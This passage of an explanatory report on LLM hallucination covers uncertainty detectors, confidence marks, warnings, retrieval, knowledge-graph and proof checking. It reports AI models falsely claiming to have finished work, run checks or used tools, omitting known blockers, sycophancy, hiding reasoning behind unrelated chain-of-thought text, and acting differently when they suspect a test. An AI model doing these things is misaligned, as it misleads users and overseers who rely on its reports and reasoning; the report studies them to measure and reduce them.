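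Their method, called RAUQ, looks for such drops. In each layer, it picks the head that gives the most attention, on average, to the preceding token. It then calculates a confidence, *c*, for each token *i* after the first:

*cᵢ* = *α* × *pᵢ* + (1 − *α*) × *aᵢ* × *cᵢ*₋₁

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token, *aᵢ* is the selected head's attention to the token before it, and *α* sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose *α* is 0.2, the token's probability is 0.5 and the previous token's confidence was 0.6. If the attention is 0.8, the new confidence is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.48. If the attention falls to 0.2, the new confidence is about 0.20. This low value carries over to the next token, so a high-probability token that follows an uncertain one doesn't immediately bring the confidence back up. RAUQ averages the logarithms of these values over the whole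 answer, reverses the sign to get an uncertainty score, and takes the highest score from the middle layers.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on 12 datasets of questions, summaries and translations. They discarded up to half of each model's answers, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how much the quality of the rest improved. On their scale, discarding at random scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, RAUQ averaged 0.41. A version of the formula without the attention weights averaged 0.33, so attention improved the score, but much of it came from the token probabilities. RAUQ added 0.3% to the running time, while semantic entropy, which generates several answers and compares them, added 450%.

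The method has several limits. It needs access to the model's internal computation, so outsiders can't use it on the closed models behind most popular chatbots. When Vazhentsev and colleagues examined wrong answers that received low uncertainty scores, they found that most of these answers repeated common misconceptions. For models trained to follow instructions, the kind people talk to, they set *α* at 0.9, which leaves the attention part with only a tenth of the weight, and replaced the token probability with a measure based on entropy.

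Hajji and colleagues tested RAUQ and several variants on six instruction-tuned models. They distinguished answers that contradicted or went beyond a supplied text from answers that were false because the model lacked knowledge of the world. Their variants measured attention to the whole input, on the theory that a model that largely ignores the supplied text is more likely to be making something up.

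In one test, the passages contradicted themselves, so the questions about them had no answer. The table shows detection scores for Qwen2.5-7B on this test and on all the tests combined. Guessing would score 50%, as in Cheng and colleagues' tests of detectors.

| Method | Self-contradictory passages | All tests combined |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 47% | 77% |
| RAUQ | 71% | 78% |
| Best attention variant on each test | 72% | 80% |

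Semantic entropy failed on the contradictory passages because the model tended to give similar wrong answers each time. It worked best when the model lacked a fact about the world, since repeated guesses then varied. A detector for document summaries might therefore rely on attention, while a detector for general questions would do better to compare several answers. The comparison is slightly biased towards the attention methods, because Hajji and colleagues chose the value of *α* that worked best on some of the same benchmarks they used for testing.

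The two groups disagree about how much the choice of head matters. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that averaging the heads largely hid the signal, but Hajji and colleagues got slightly better overall results from averaging in five of their six models. Either way, programs have advantages over a person looking at a heatmap because they can compare thousands of weights, combine them with the token probabilities and follow the changes from one token to the next. RAUQ also uses attention between the words of the answer, which a heatmap of the user's question would not show.

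A detector can be useful even when the model's text shows no doubt. One model had higher internal uncertainty on questions that a supplied passage couldn't answer than on answerable ones, but it still tended to give a wrong answer instead of declining. An interface could show readers that uncertainty.

### Confidence marks and doubtful words

The simplest way to show a model's confidence is with a number or a coloured mark. The experts in Carvallo and colleagues' study clearly preferred a probability to marked words. Ray and colleagues' results also suggest that people might do better if shown a direct prediction of whether the model will fail, rather than an error map. The network behind their maps predicted the model's failures with about 70% accuracy, while people who saw the maps reached only 60%.

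The usefulness of a confidence mark depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 85 are right and 15 are wrong, and the interface flags 9 of the wrong ones (60%) and 17 of the right ones (20%). That is a detection score of 70%, about the same as for the confidence reports that Damani and colleagues trained a model to give. A reader who rejected every flagged answer would keep 74 answers, 6 of them wrong, so the error rate would fall from 15% to about 8%. But the reader would also lose a fifth of the right answers.

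A reader who instead looked up the 26 flagged answers would catch the same 9 errors and keep all the right answers. Moderately accurate marks are therefore more useful for choosing which answers to check than for deciding which to believe. Their reliability is also limited by that of the model's confidence, which preference training often inflates.

A mark on the whole answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. RAUQ calculates a confidence for each token, so an interface could shade "falcon" and leave the rest of the sentence plain. This would look like an attention heatmap, but the colour would show how likely a word is to be wrong instead of how much the model used it. Ray and colleagues' error maps apply a similar idea to images. They helped people anticipate failures, though one version also made people doubt more of the right answers. The medical experts' preferences suggest that shading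 would be better than bars or other precise scales.

If an interface shades doubtful words, readers may assume the unshaded ones have been verified, even where the detector has missed an error. With RAUQ, the unshaded words would include many popular misconceptions, which readers are already inclined to believe.

### Warnings

A general warning is easier to implement than a detector because it doesn't have to identify particular errors. In an online experiment with 419 people, some participants saw a warning about hallucinations before rating the accuracy of genuine text and of text with minor or major fabrications. The warning lowered their ratings of both kinds of fabricated text but had no significant effect on their ratings of genuine text. However, people who rate a text as less accurate may still accept it, and they may stop reading the warning if it appears under every answer.

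The content of a warning probably matters too. Another experiment, with 508 people, tested a disclaimer about the uncertain training data behind a chatbot that gave information on nanoparticles in sunscreen. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information, and their existing attitudes mattered more. Readers warned about made-up content know what to look for, but a disclaimer about training data gives them little idea of what might be wrong with an answer.

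The style of an answer can also counteract warnings. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar on how conversational chatbots affect trust. People are often wary of machines because they expect them to lack human intuition and judgement. This wariness weakened as the chatbot became more conversational, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong".

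### Sources and checking tools

Links to sources let the reader check a claim against something outside the model, whereas a heatmap or a confidence mark depends on the same computation that produced the error. But a link helps only if the source exists, it supports the claim, and the reader opens it. Models also invent citations, and a list of plausible references can make a false answer look better supported than one with no references.

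Liao and Sundar found that verification tools can make users more sceptical of a chatbot's answers. As with warnings, this helps only if the extra doubt is mainly about false answers.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied people who used a chatbot to search for information and had fact-checking tools available. People continued to rely on the chatbot despite the tools. Whether they checked an answer depended largely on the person, as some always checked and others never did. People were also more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong if its tone was warmer.

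An average result for a checking tool could therefore hide large differences between users. Suppose a third of users open the source every time and recognise nine false answers in ten, while everyone else never opens it. Users would catch 30% of false answers overall, but the tool would not help most of them. Making the sources clearer or more accurate would mainly help the people who already check. To protect the rest, the system would have to run the check itself before showing the answer.

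Yazan and colleagues also found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate. The additional sources may have exposed some of the first one's mistakes, but the people who consulted them may also have been more careful. A second model is most likely to help when the first one's errors are arbitrary, such as a made-up birthday, because it probably won't produce the same error. It is less useful for catching misconceptions that are common in the text both models were trained on, since both may repeat them.

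## Which failures remain in models trained with these methods?

Recent models invent fewer references and make fewer factual errors than those from a year or two ago. But they still misreport their own work, present outdated rules as current and agree with users who are wrong. Training seems to have helped most where mistakes are easy to check. Much of the improvement may come from models learning when to hold back, and that restraint can fail in unfamiliar situations or weaken in a later version.

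### Errors that users reported

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on real ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. The test measured how often the new reply contained any factual error and how often it repeated the flagged one (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. The gains were largest at the fastest settings, where the model reasons least.

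Error rates on this test should be much higher than in ordinary use, because every conversation in it had already led a model into a mistake. OpenAI warns readers not to treat these rates as typical.

Choosing conversations this way can also exaggerate progress. Suppose an old model and a new one each make an error in 500 of 10,000 conversations, but on unrelated questions, and users flag 100 of the old model's errors. If both models are then tested on those 100 conversations, the old one might repeat 70 of its errors, while the new one, with its 5% error rate, would make about five. The new model would look 14 times better, although the two are equally reliable. Real models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so the actual bias would be smaller. The bias would affect the comparison with Sol most if some of the flagged conversations came from Sol.

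The test also misses errors that nobody noticed, because a user who believes a false answer has no reason to flag it. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, evaluators accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers that the question-answering models gave after RLHF.

### What fell from 12.2% to 4.2%

The figure that news reports repeated most after Astra's launch is probably unrelated to these conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports it as a fall in the "hallucination rate" from 12.2% for Sol to 4.2% for Astra. But OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the same two percentages with the alignment tests, as results of an internal fabrication benchmark.

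According to the post, Astra was also three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its "capabilities and affordances", meaning what it can do and which tools it has. That is close to the ratio of the two benchmark figures (12.2 divided by 4.2 is 2.9), so the benchmark probably measures false claims a model makes about itself. A chatbot would fail such a test if it promised to email a report but had no way to send email.

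The match isn't certain, because the published percentages could come from OpenAI's test of false reports in programming, run at a setting other than maximum reasoning effort. That test covers claims about tool access, and at maximum effort Sol's failure rate was four times Astra's. The published figures also changed on launch day. According to 新智元's *OpenAI GPT-6跑分作弊被抓包了* (2026), the post showed 2.0% and 9.4% for a time before OpenAI restored the original values, and the company had not responded to questions about the changes.

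On either reading, 4.2% is not the share of Astra's statements that are false. A model could improve greatly on this benchmark and still invent as many birthdays and book titles as before.

### Reports of work that never happened

A model's false reports about its own work matter more as people give it longer tasks, because they see less of what it did. For its programming test, OpenAI chose tasks that were likely to produce misleading reports. It then examined each final message for false claims that the model had completed an action, had access to a tool, had run a check or was still working in the background.

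Another test gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, but makes the search tool unavailable. The model fails if it doesn't say so in its final message. For example, when a user asks for today's exchange rate, it might give a remembered rate as if it had just looked it up. Even if the rate were right, the user would be misled about where it came from. At maximum effort, Sol failed this test ten times as often as Astra.

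These are large improvements, but a ratio doesn't show how often the models still fail. A tenfold drop could take a failure rate from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. The programming tasks also overstate the failure rate in ordinary use, because OpenAI selected them to provoke failures.

Both tests left out the standing instructions that OpenAI adds in its own products to discourage such behaviour. ChatGPT users should therefore see false reports less often than they occurred in the tests. A company that builds its own product on the model might not get the same protection unless it writes similar instructions.

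In a simulation of more ordinary work, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol, another model in the family, 50,319 programming tasks taken from its employees' use. An automated check flagged lower-severity problems in 14.80% of tasks, compared with 19.67% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Concealed uncertainty and deception were among the categories that fell most. Many of GPT-6 Sol's remaining flags were for other problems, such as ignoring instructions.

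The two new models in OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The card includes a section on "blocker deception".

For example, a model might write a program to move customer records to a new database, find that it can't connect to the old one, and test the program on ten made-up records. It might then report that the program is finished and all the tests passed. Both statements are true, but the user will probably conclude that the program works on the real data. A fact-checker that looks for false sentences would find nothing wrong, so someone has to compare the report with the session log to notice what was left out.

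### Fewer invented references, more flattery

Invented references may be the failure that has most clearly faded. Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague collected 50 widely cited behaviours that researchers had reported in language models between late 2022 and late 2025. They then gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Губайловский writes in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared in newer models, and that the newest models almost never cited works that don't exist.

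The behaviours that disappeared lasted about 16 months on average. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within six weeks of the first report, while a stereotyped way of describing Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years. The average will probably rise, because behaviours first reported in late 2025 have had only a year to disappear, and any that disappear later will have lasted longer. About 60% of the reported weaknesses were still visible two years after publication.

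Other evidence on references is less encouraging. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), a March audit of several models, describes fabrication as routine. For instance, models attach real authors to invented titles, producing references that look almost the same as genuine ones. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) cites reports of 100 newly found fabrications in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and of 300 papers with invented references at language-processing conferences. It also mentions a University of Hong Kong professor who resigned as associate dean in December 2025 over AI-generated references.

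These findings can all be true. The Stanford study tested the newest models, while a paper published in 2025 may contain references from a model released in 2024, or from a cheap one without search. Even a rare failure produces many bad references when millions of people use models to write. According to the March audit, existing studies test models on requests for citations, so they don't measure how often models add invented ones without being asked.

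The Stanford researchers found that three weaknesses had worsened, including sycophancy. If someone insists that a medicine is safe with alcohol when it isn't, a sycophantic model will present that falsehood as fact, even if it had just given the right answer.

References plausibly improved while sycophancy grew because a developer can automatically check whether a cited work exists and penalise the model for inventing one, while agreeing with the user often earns the model a higher rating. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it praised even harmful ideas. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on users' momentary likes and dislikes in training.

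### Small error rates in long conversations

Even when few replies contain an error, the chance of meeting one over many replies can be high. Aigazine summarises the hallucination results in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares three models on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The last column of the table shows the chance of at least one major error in 20 replies, assuming each reply carries the same independent risk.

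| Model | Incorrect claims | Replies with a major error | At least one major error in 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | ~78% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | ~84% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | ~70% |

Even a model that makes a major error in 1% of replies would have about an 18% chance of making at least one in 20 replies, if errors were independent. Real errors cluster in difficult subjects, so many 20-reply conversations would contain none and some would contain several. In Sadi and colleagues' experiments, changing a false opening often changed the later claims, so an early mistake can also affect much later replies.

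The table also shows that progress isn't steady, since GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures. Aigazine reports a reduction of 30 to 40% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 made 34% fewer major errors than GPT-5.1, which fits that range, but only 21% fewer than GPT-5.

Results also depend heavily on the test. At launch, GPT-5's reasoning version made a major error in 4.8% of replies, and 4.5% of its claims were false. Here the share of replies with a major error is higher, but the share of false claims is only a quarter as large. Rates from different system cards therefore aren't directly comparable, even when they have the same name.

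### Outdated and inconsistent answers

In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact looked for failures that matter to people asking about public services and politics. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. By hand, they marked repeated answers to 22 of the questions, including ones on voter identification and support for asylum seekers. They judged accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

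The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive topics. However, some gave outdated figures or described replaced policies as current. Several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. For example, a reply that patients pay a fixed charge for each prescription may be right for England, but prescriptions are free in the other three nations.

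Outdated answers are hard for a model to avoid through better calibration. A rule that was correct for years appears many times in the training text, so the model may give the old version confidently and consistently. Methods that look for disagreement between repeated answers would then find none. The person asking can't tell that the answer is out of date, and may miss a payment or a deadline because of it.

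Full Fact put the same 22 questions to chatbots each day and found a handful of clear failures of consistency, including one chatbot that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Daily repetition can catch failures that a single test would miss, but most people ask a question only once. If a chatbot answers wrongly on three days out of ten, seven in ten users will find it reliable and the other three will get a wrong answer without warning. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general error rate.

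### Reasoning text under the model's control

Chains of thought may also become less useful for catching these failures as models get better at controlling them. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about the form or content of their chain of thought while still solving a problem. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, GPT-6 Sol in 23.2% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%.

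In one test, the models were asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. The two Sol models went on reasoning about the question. Astra gave the right answer, but its text described sunlight on a wooden desk, a ceramic mug and dust in the air, and did not show how it had recalled the name.

OpenAI told the models to do this, so the test measures their ability to do it rather than their tendency to. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. But hard problems still seem to need visible steps. GPT-6 Sol usually solved certain mathematics problems when asked openly, but almost always failed when it had to solve them secretly during a programming task. This supports METR's view that reasoning text is most informative on tasks too complex to do without it. The text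 offers less and less protection against simple invented facts.

### Equal accuracy, different failures

Two models with the same accuracy can need different safeguards because the remaining failures differ so much. The table uses invented numbers for two models that each complete 900 of 1,000 tasks correctly.

| Errors per 1,000 tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up details that change from run to run | 70 | 10 |
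| Outdated facts that the model repeats consistently | 20 | 60 |
| Reports of work that it never did | 10 | 30 |
| All errors | 100 | 100 |

If asking again exposed 80% of the made-up details and none of the other errors, Model A would have 44 undetected errors and Model B would have 92. An up-to-date reference source would help more with Model B's outdated facts, and only a record of the model's actions would expose its false reports.

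Model B is the worse choice for someone who wants an assistant to run tests overnight, but it would rank higher on a benchmark of short factual questions. Such a benchmark would count only the errors in the first two rows, which total 70 for Model B and 90 for Model A.

### Does training remove the tendency or suppress it?

If training had removed the tendency to confabulate, a model would avoid baseless claims even in situations unlike those it trained on. But the model may have only learned a habit of declining to answer or reporting a problem, in which case it confabulates again when something prevents it from doing either.

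When a model lacks a fact, training is better described as suppressing confabulation than as removing it. Chen and colleagues' trained model declined most of the questions it would have got wrong, but it gave wrong answers again when instructed to guess. Learning to decline is still useful. People also avoid false statements by recognising what they don't know, even though they can still guess.

The Stanford results leave the same question open for other weaknesses. The researchers reused prompts from well-known papers, which developers can also read. A model may have learned the right response to a famous prompt, such as how many Rs are in "strawberry", without improving on less familiar versions. Testing the same 50 behaviours with new prompts would help to show which have really gone.

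OpenAI tried to address this by building several of Astra's alignment tests after training finished. It regards the results as some evidence that good behaviour carries over to new situations. But the tests it specifically describes as built after training concern whether the model respects restrictions, so they provide little evidence about whether it would admit to a failed search.

Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In the simulated programming work, Astra's reasoning showed signs of such suspicion in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.75% in the original traffic. OpenAI checked whether this explained GPT-6 Sol's improvement by removing every task in which any of the three models had expressed suspicion. Serious flags still fell by about the same amount, at 37% compared with 36%. This makes suspicion a less likely explanation for that model's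 improvement, but it doesn't rule out unstated suspicion. Mowshowitz believes that Astra often recognises tests without saying so. He also expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he treats unchanged scores from one model to the next as a sign of decline.

A model's internals could provide stronger evidence than its behaviour alone. A model might decline by default and answer only when an internal signal marks a name as familiar. This would work well for unknown people and famous ones. It could fail for a minor academic whose name appears often in the training text but whose date of birth doesn't, because the familiar name would stop the model from declining even though it hadn't learned the date.

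Researchers can test such an idea by steering, which means changing the model's internal activations while it runs:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the list of activations at some point in the network, *v* is a direction in the same space, and *α* sets how much of *v* is added. To get *v*, a researcher could subtract the average activations for unfamiliar names from the average for familiar ones. If adding *v* made the model invent facts about unfamiliar people, and subtracting it made the model decline questions about familiar ones, *v* would have a causal effect on whether the model answers.

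That result wouldn't show that the same signal causes most confabulation in ordinary use, since a model might produce false answers through several mechanisms. It also wouldn't show that the direction represents truth. An intervention that makes a model decline to answer more often may reduce true answers as well as false ones, so researchers would need to count both.

Steering alone would not show whether training merely suppresses confabulation, because a strong enough push can make almost any model produce nonsense. A more informative experiment would apply the same pushes to a model before and after training, along with random pushes of equal size. If a small push along *v* restored the old rate of invented facts while random pushes had no effect, training probably left the original mechanism in place and suppressed it. If pushes that easily affected the original model had little effect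 on the trained one, that would suggest training had changed the mechanism itself.

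## What have structural alternatives achieved?

Structural alternatives have come closest to eliminating false answers in formal mathematics, where software can reject any invalid step. Systems that compare each claim with a database can also block falsehoods, but only on subjects the database covers. Web search, which is far more common, has halved error rates in some tests, but any particular answer may still be wrong. All these methods are meant to keep false statements from reaching the user, whether or not training has removed the model's tendency to produce them.

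### Retrieval

Retrieval gives a model documents to answer from. In a typical system, software converts the question and every passage in a collection into lists of numbers, finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's, and inserts those passages into the prompt. The model then writes an answer, often with links. With web search, the model usually writes the queries itself and chooses which pages to open. The software guarantees only that the passages came from the collection or the web, and doesn't check the answer against them.

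On short factual questions, the gains from search are large. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5's reasoning version got 55% of SimpleQA questions right without web access and 95.1% with search. About 3% of the answers in the test's answer key are thought to be wrong, so there is little room for improvement. On Google's FACTS benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% on questions it had to answer from memory and 73.2% on a separate set where it could search, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. Because the questions differed, the gap in scores isn't due to search alone.

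Fan and colleagues built a harder test, with 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model generated two follow-up questions in each conversation, and every prompt included an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. An automated judge retrieved the sources, including full PDFs, and counted a claim as hallucinated if the reference was wrong or the source didn't support the claim. For programming, it counted responses that used nonexistent packages or functions. The table shows hallucination rates without and with web search.

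| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by nearly 30% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Two of the individual rates rose by two or three points, which could be due to chance. The rates overstate how much of the text is false, because a true claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source doesn't contain it. The judge also made mistakes, agreeing with human reviewers 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, in a sample of about 120 claims.

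Search had a similar proportional effect in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2, where up to 10.9% of responses contained incorrect information without browsing and 5.8% with it, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). All these models date from 2025. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI doesn't give separate factual error rates with and without search.

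Error rates also depend on the software around the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested four recent models in six configurations, with reasoning switched off. GPT-6.1 Sol's hallucination rate was 3.9% in one configuration and 19.6% in another. The other three models' rates rose by 20 to 23 percentage points between the same two configurations. A single score for a model is therefore a poor guide to the error rates of products built on it.

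### Missing, wrong and misread documents

Suppose a tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give before raising the rent, and the law requires 60 days. A system that uses retrieval could wrongly answer "30 days" in several ways:

- **Missing document.** The collection doesn't contain the law, so the model answers from memory.
- **Wrong document.** The search returns a repealed version of the law, which did say 30 days, and the model reports it accurately.
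- **Misread document.** The search returns the current law, but the model picks out a 30-day period that applies to a different kind of tenancy.

Comparing the answer with the retrieved text would expose the misreading and the guess from memory, since the text supports neither. The answer based on the repealed law would pass, because it matches the retrieved text. Preventing that error requires a better search, such as one that filters laws by date and place.

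It matters a lot whether a model admits that a document is missing. In a separate test of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models tended to decline questions about invented artworks and papers but often gave false answers about real, obscure ones. They suggest that real but obscure works appear in the training text just enough to encourage a guess. If so, a failed search is most likely to lead to a false answer when the subject exists and the model has seen its name.

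Search greatly reduces invented references but is less effective at ensuring that the cited source supports the claim. The table shows how often each failure occurred in answers about research papers, with and without search. A single claim can have both failures.

| Model | Wrong reference | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |

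Misreading is probably only part of the reason. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model could therefore find the right paper, see only its title or abstract, and make up the details. A reader who checked only that the paper existed would not notice the error. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often than Claude, which relied more on encyclopedias, so the inability to open PDFs may explain much of the gap between them.

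Supplying a document doesn't reliably keep a model's answers faithful to it either. Hacks/Hackers lists scores of 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the part of the FACTS benchmark that tests this.

The industry had promoted commercial legal research tools that answer from retrieved documents as "hallucination-free". Varun Magesh and colleagues tested such tools in a study published in 2025 and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of cases, as Ackermann and Emanuilov report. Most of the legal questions in Fan and colleagues' test come from that study, and the newer models still had hallucination rates of 33.0% and 35.6% with search. The newer test counts individual claims and covers general chatbots instead of specialised legal tools, so the similar rates don't show a lack of progress.

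On these legal questions, the amount of reasoning affected GPT-5.2's rate more than search did. Without search, the rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 33.5% at medium effort and 25.7% at high effort. Many of the questions resemble bar exam problems, where applying a well-known rule correctly may matter more than finding a document.

Search also doesn't remove earlier mistakes from a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in models' first replies reappeared in later replies.

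### Checking claims against a database

A stricter approach is to check the answer after the model writes it. The Licensing Oracle, the system behind the argument in *Incentives or Ontology?* that confabulation is structural, does this with a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. One entry might record that the Colorado River (subject) has a length (relation) of 2,334,000 metres (object). Ackermann and Emanuilov describe the process as follows:

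1. Software retrieves the part of the graph related to the question.
2. The language model writes an answer using those facts.
3. A smaller neural network extracts the answer's factual claims and puts them in the same three-part form.
4. The system looks up each claim in the graph and tests it against fixed rules, such as that a river's source must be higher than its mouth.
5. If any claim is missing from the graph or breaks a rule, the user gets "I don't know". Otherwise the user gets the answer.

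The Oracle answered 89.1% of questions about American rivers correctly and gave no false answers, so it must have declined the other 10.9%. Ordinary retrieval got 89.5% right and could not decline, so presumably about 10.5% of its answers were wrong. On these figures, the check turned nearly all the wrong answers into refusals and lost almost no right ones. None of the training methods that reward abstention came close to that trade-off.

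However, the test strongly favoured the Oracle. Ackermann and Emanuilov generated the questions from the same river data they used to build the graph, so the graph was unusually likely to contain the answers. A language model had also filled in about 15% of the graph's attributes, so the system could have approved some claims because they matched details that model had made up. A second test, with 595 questions about which philosophers influenced one another, gave nearly the same accuracy (89.0%), but it also used a graph built for the subject.

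The perfect scores in *Incentives or Ontology?* mostly result from how the paper defines them. It counts a refusal as appropriate if the graph doesn't support the claim, and the Oracle refuses when it can't find the claim in the graph. Unless extraction goes wrong, nearly every refusal must therefore count as appropriate. If the model correctly named a tributary that the graph omits, the Oracle would block a true answer and the score would still be perfect. The score for false answers has the same problem, since the Oracle passes only claims it finds in the graph. Ackermann and Emanuilov explain perfect "abstention precision" as meaning that every answer the Oracle allowed was correct, which is a different measure.

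The evaluation also assumed that the extraction step worked perfectly, although it is probably the weakest part of the system. In the paper's simplified example, the graph gives the Colorado's length as "2334000.0" and the extracted claim gives it as "2334000". A program that compared the text exactly would find a mismatch and reject a true statement. Accepting a false statement is a more serious error. In the published outline of the program, the system rejects an answer only if an extracted claim fails, so an answer from which the extractor gets no claims reaches the user unchecked.

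Even with perfect extraction, the Oracle guarantees only that each claim matches the graph. A false claim passes if the graph is wrong, and so does a true claim that doesn't answer the question, such as a statement about where the Colorado rises in reply to a question about its length. The paper also reports that the system rejected only 50% of the claims that broke its logical rules, which fits poorly with its claim of a guarantee. Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that the Oracle can't yet handle ambiguous names, facts that change over time or conclusions that combine several facts. It is best suited to narrow subjects with a well-maintained database, such as a company's product catalogue.

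### Another model as the checker

Most subjects have no complete database, so developers often ask a second language model to check the first one's answer. Qiu and colleagues tested 14 models as checkers on their HaluCheck benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on passages about real subjects, scoring about 84% in Chinese and 85% in English. Most of the others scored between 50% and 70%. A model that always answered "uncertain" would have scored 50%.

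A checker with 84% accuracy would produce many false alarms if most of the text it checked was true. Suppose it is right 84% of the time on both true and false claims, and 50 of 1,000 claims are false. It would catch 42 false claims and miss 8, but it would also flag 152 true ones, so nearly four in five warnings would be mistaken. Blocking every flagged claim would remove many true ones, so it would be better to check them more thoroughly.

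The models were worse at checking the work of AI agents, which plan tasks and use tools. Qiu and colleagues took real records of such work and planted subtle errors, such as an invented assumption in the plan or a misreading of a search result. The best score was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese, where most models did little better than guessing. General knowledge helps little with these errors because the checker has to compare each step with earlier instructions and results.

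Training the checker didn't reliably improve it. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 5,000 pairs of correct and altered examples. Both models improved on new HaluCheck examples but did worse on English texts and agent records from other benchmarks. They had probably learned to recognise the kinds of error in HaluCheck more than errors in general.

### Proof checkers

In formal mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a language that a computer can check. In Lean, a widely used system of this kind, a small core program verifies that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. A model can therefore make many failed attempts without misleading the user, as long as the user sees only a proof that passes.

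Proof checking in Lean gives the strongest guarantee of any method discussed here. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model or how confident its text sounds, but it does require Lean's core program to be correct and the proof to contain no hidden assumptions. Lean lets authors leave a marked gap in a proof or add their own axioms, so a careful reader uses Lean to list everything the proof assumes.

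The guarantee covers the proof, but not whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to show that a business can't make a loss and writes that, for any natural numbers *a* (income) and *b* (costs), *a* − *b* is at least zero. Lean accepts a proof of this because the natural numbers include no negatives and Lean defines subtraction on them to stop at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that a real business can't spend more than it earns.

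A person still has to read the formal statement and compare it with the original question. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, since a one-line theorem can have a proof thousands of lines long. But the definitions the theorem uses also have to be right, and mistakes in them can be easy to miss.

The same problem affects attempts to apply formal logic to ordinary text. Ackermann and Emanuilov describe LINC, a 2023 system in which a language model translates sentences into logic and a theorem prover works out what follows. If the model translated "Only members may vote" as "All members may vote", and the text added that Dana was a member, the prover would correctly conclude from the mistranslation that Dana may vote. The original text doesn't support this, because members might also have to meet other conditions.

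Running a program provides a weaker check of a similar kind. Fan and colleagues give the example of a call to `pandas.read_jsonl`, a function that doesn't exist. Python would stop with an error when it reached that line, however plausible the name looked. But a program that runs without errors may still do the wrong thing, and neither proof checkers nor programming languages can verify facts such as a stranger's birthday.

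### Checks during generation

Other methods work while the model produces its answer. The simplest is constrained decoding, in which software removes any next token that would break a fixed grammar. This guarantees the form of the output. For example, it can ensure that every reference has an author, a year and a title in the right order, but all three could still be invented.

Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues developed, estimates whether a model is guessing. The software asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. It then calculates:

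*H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*

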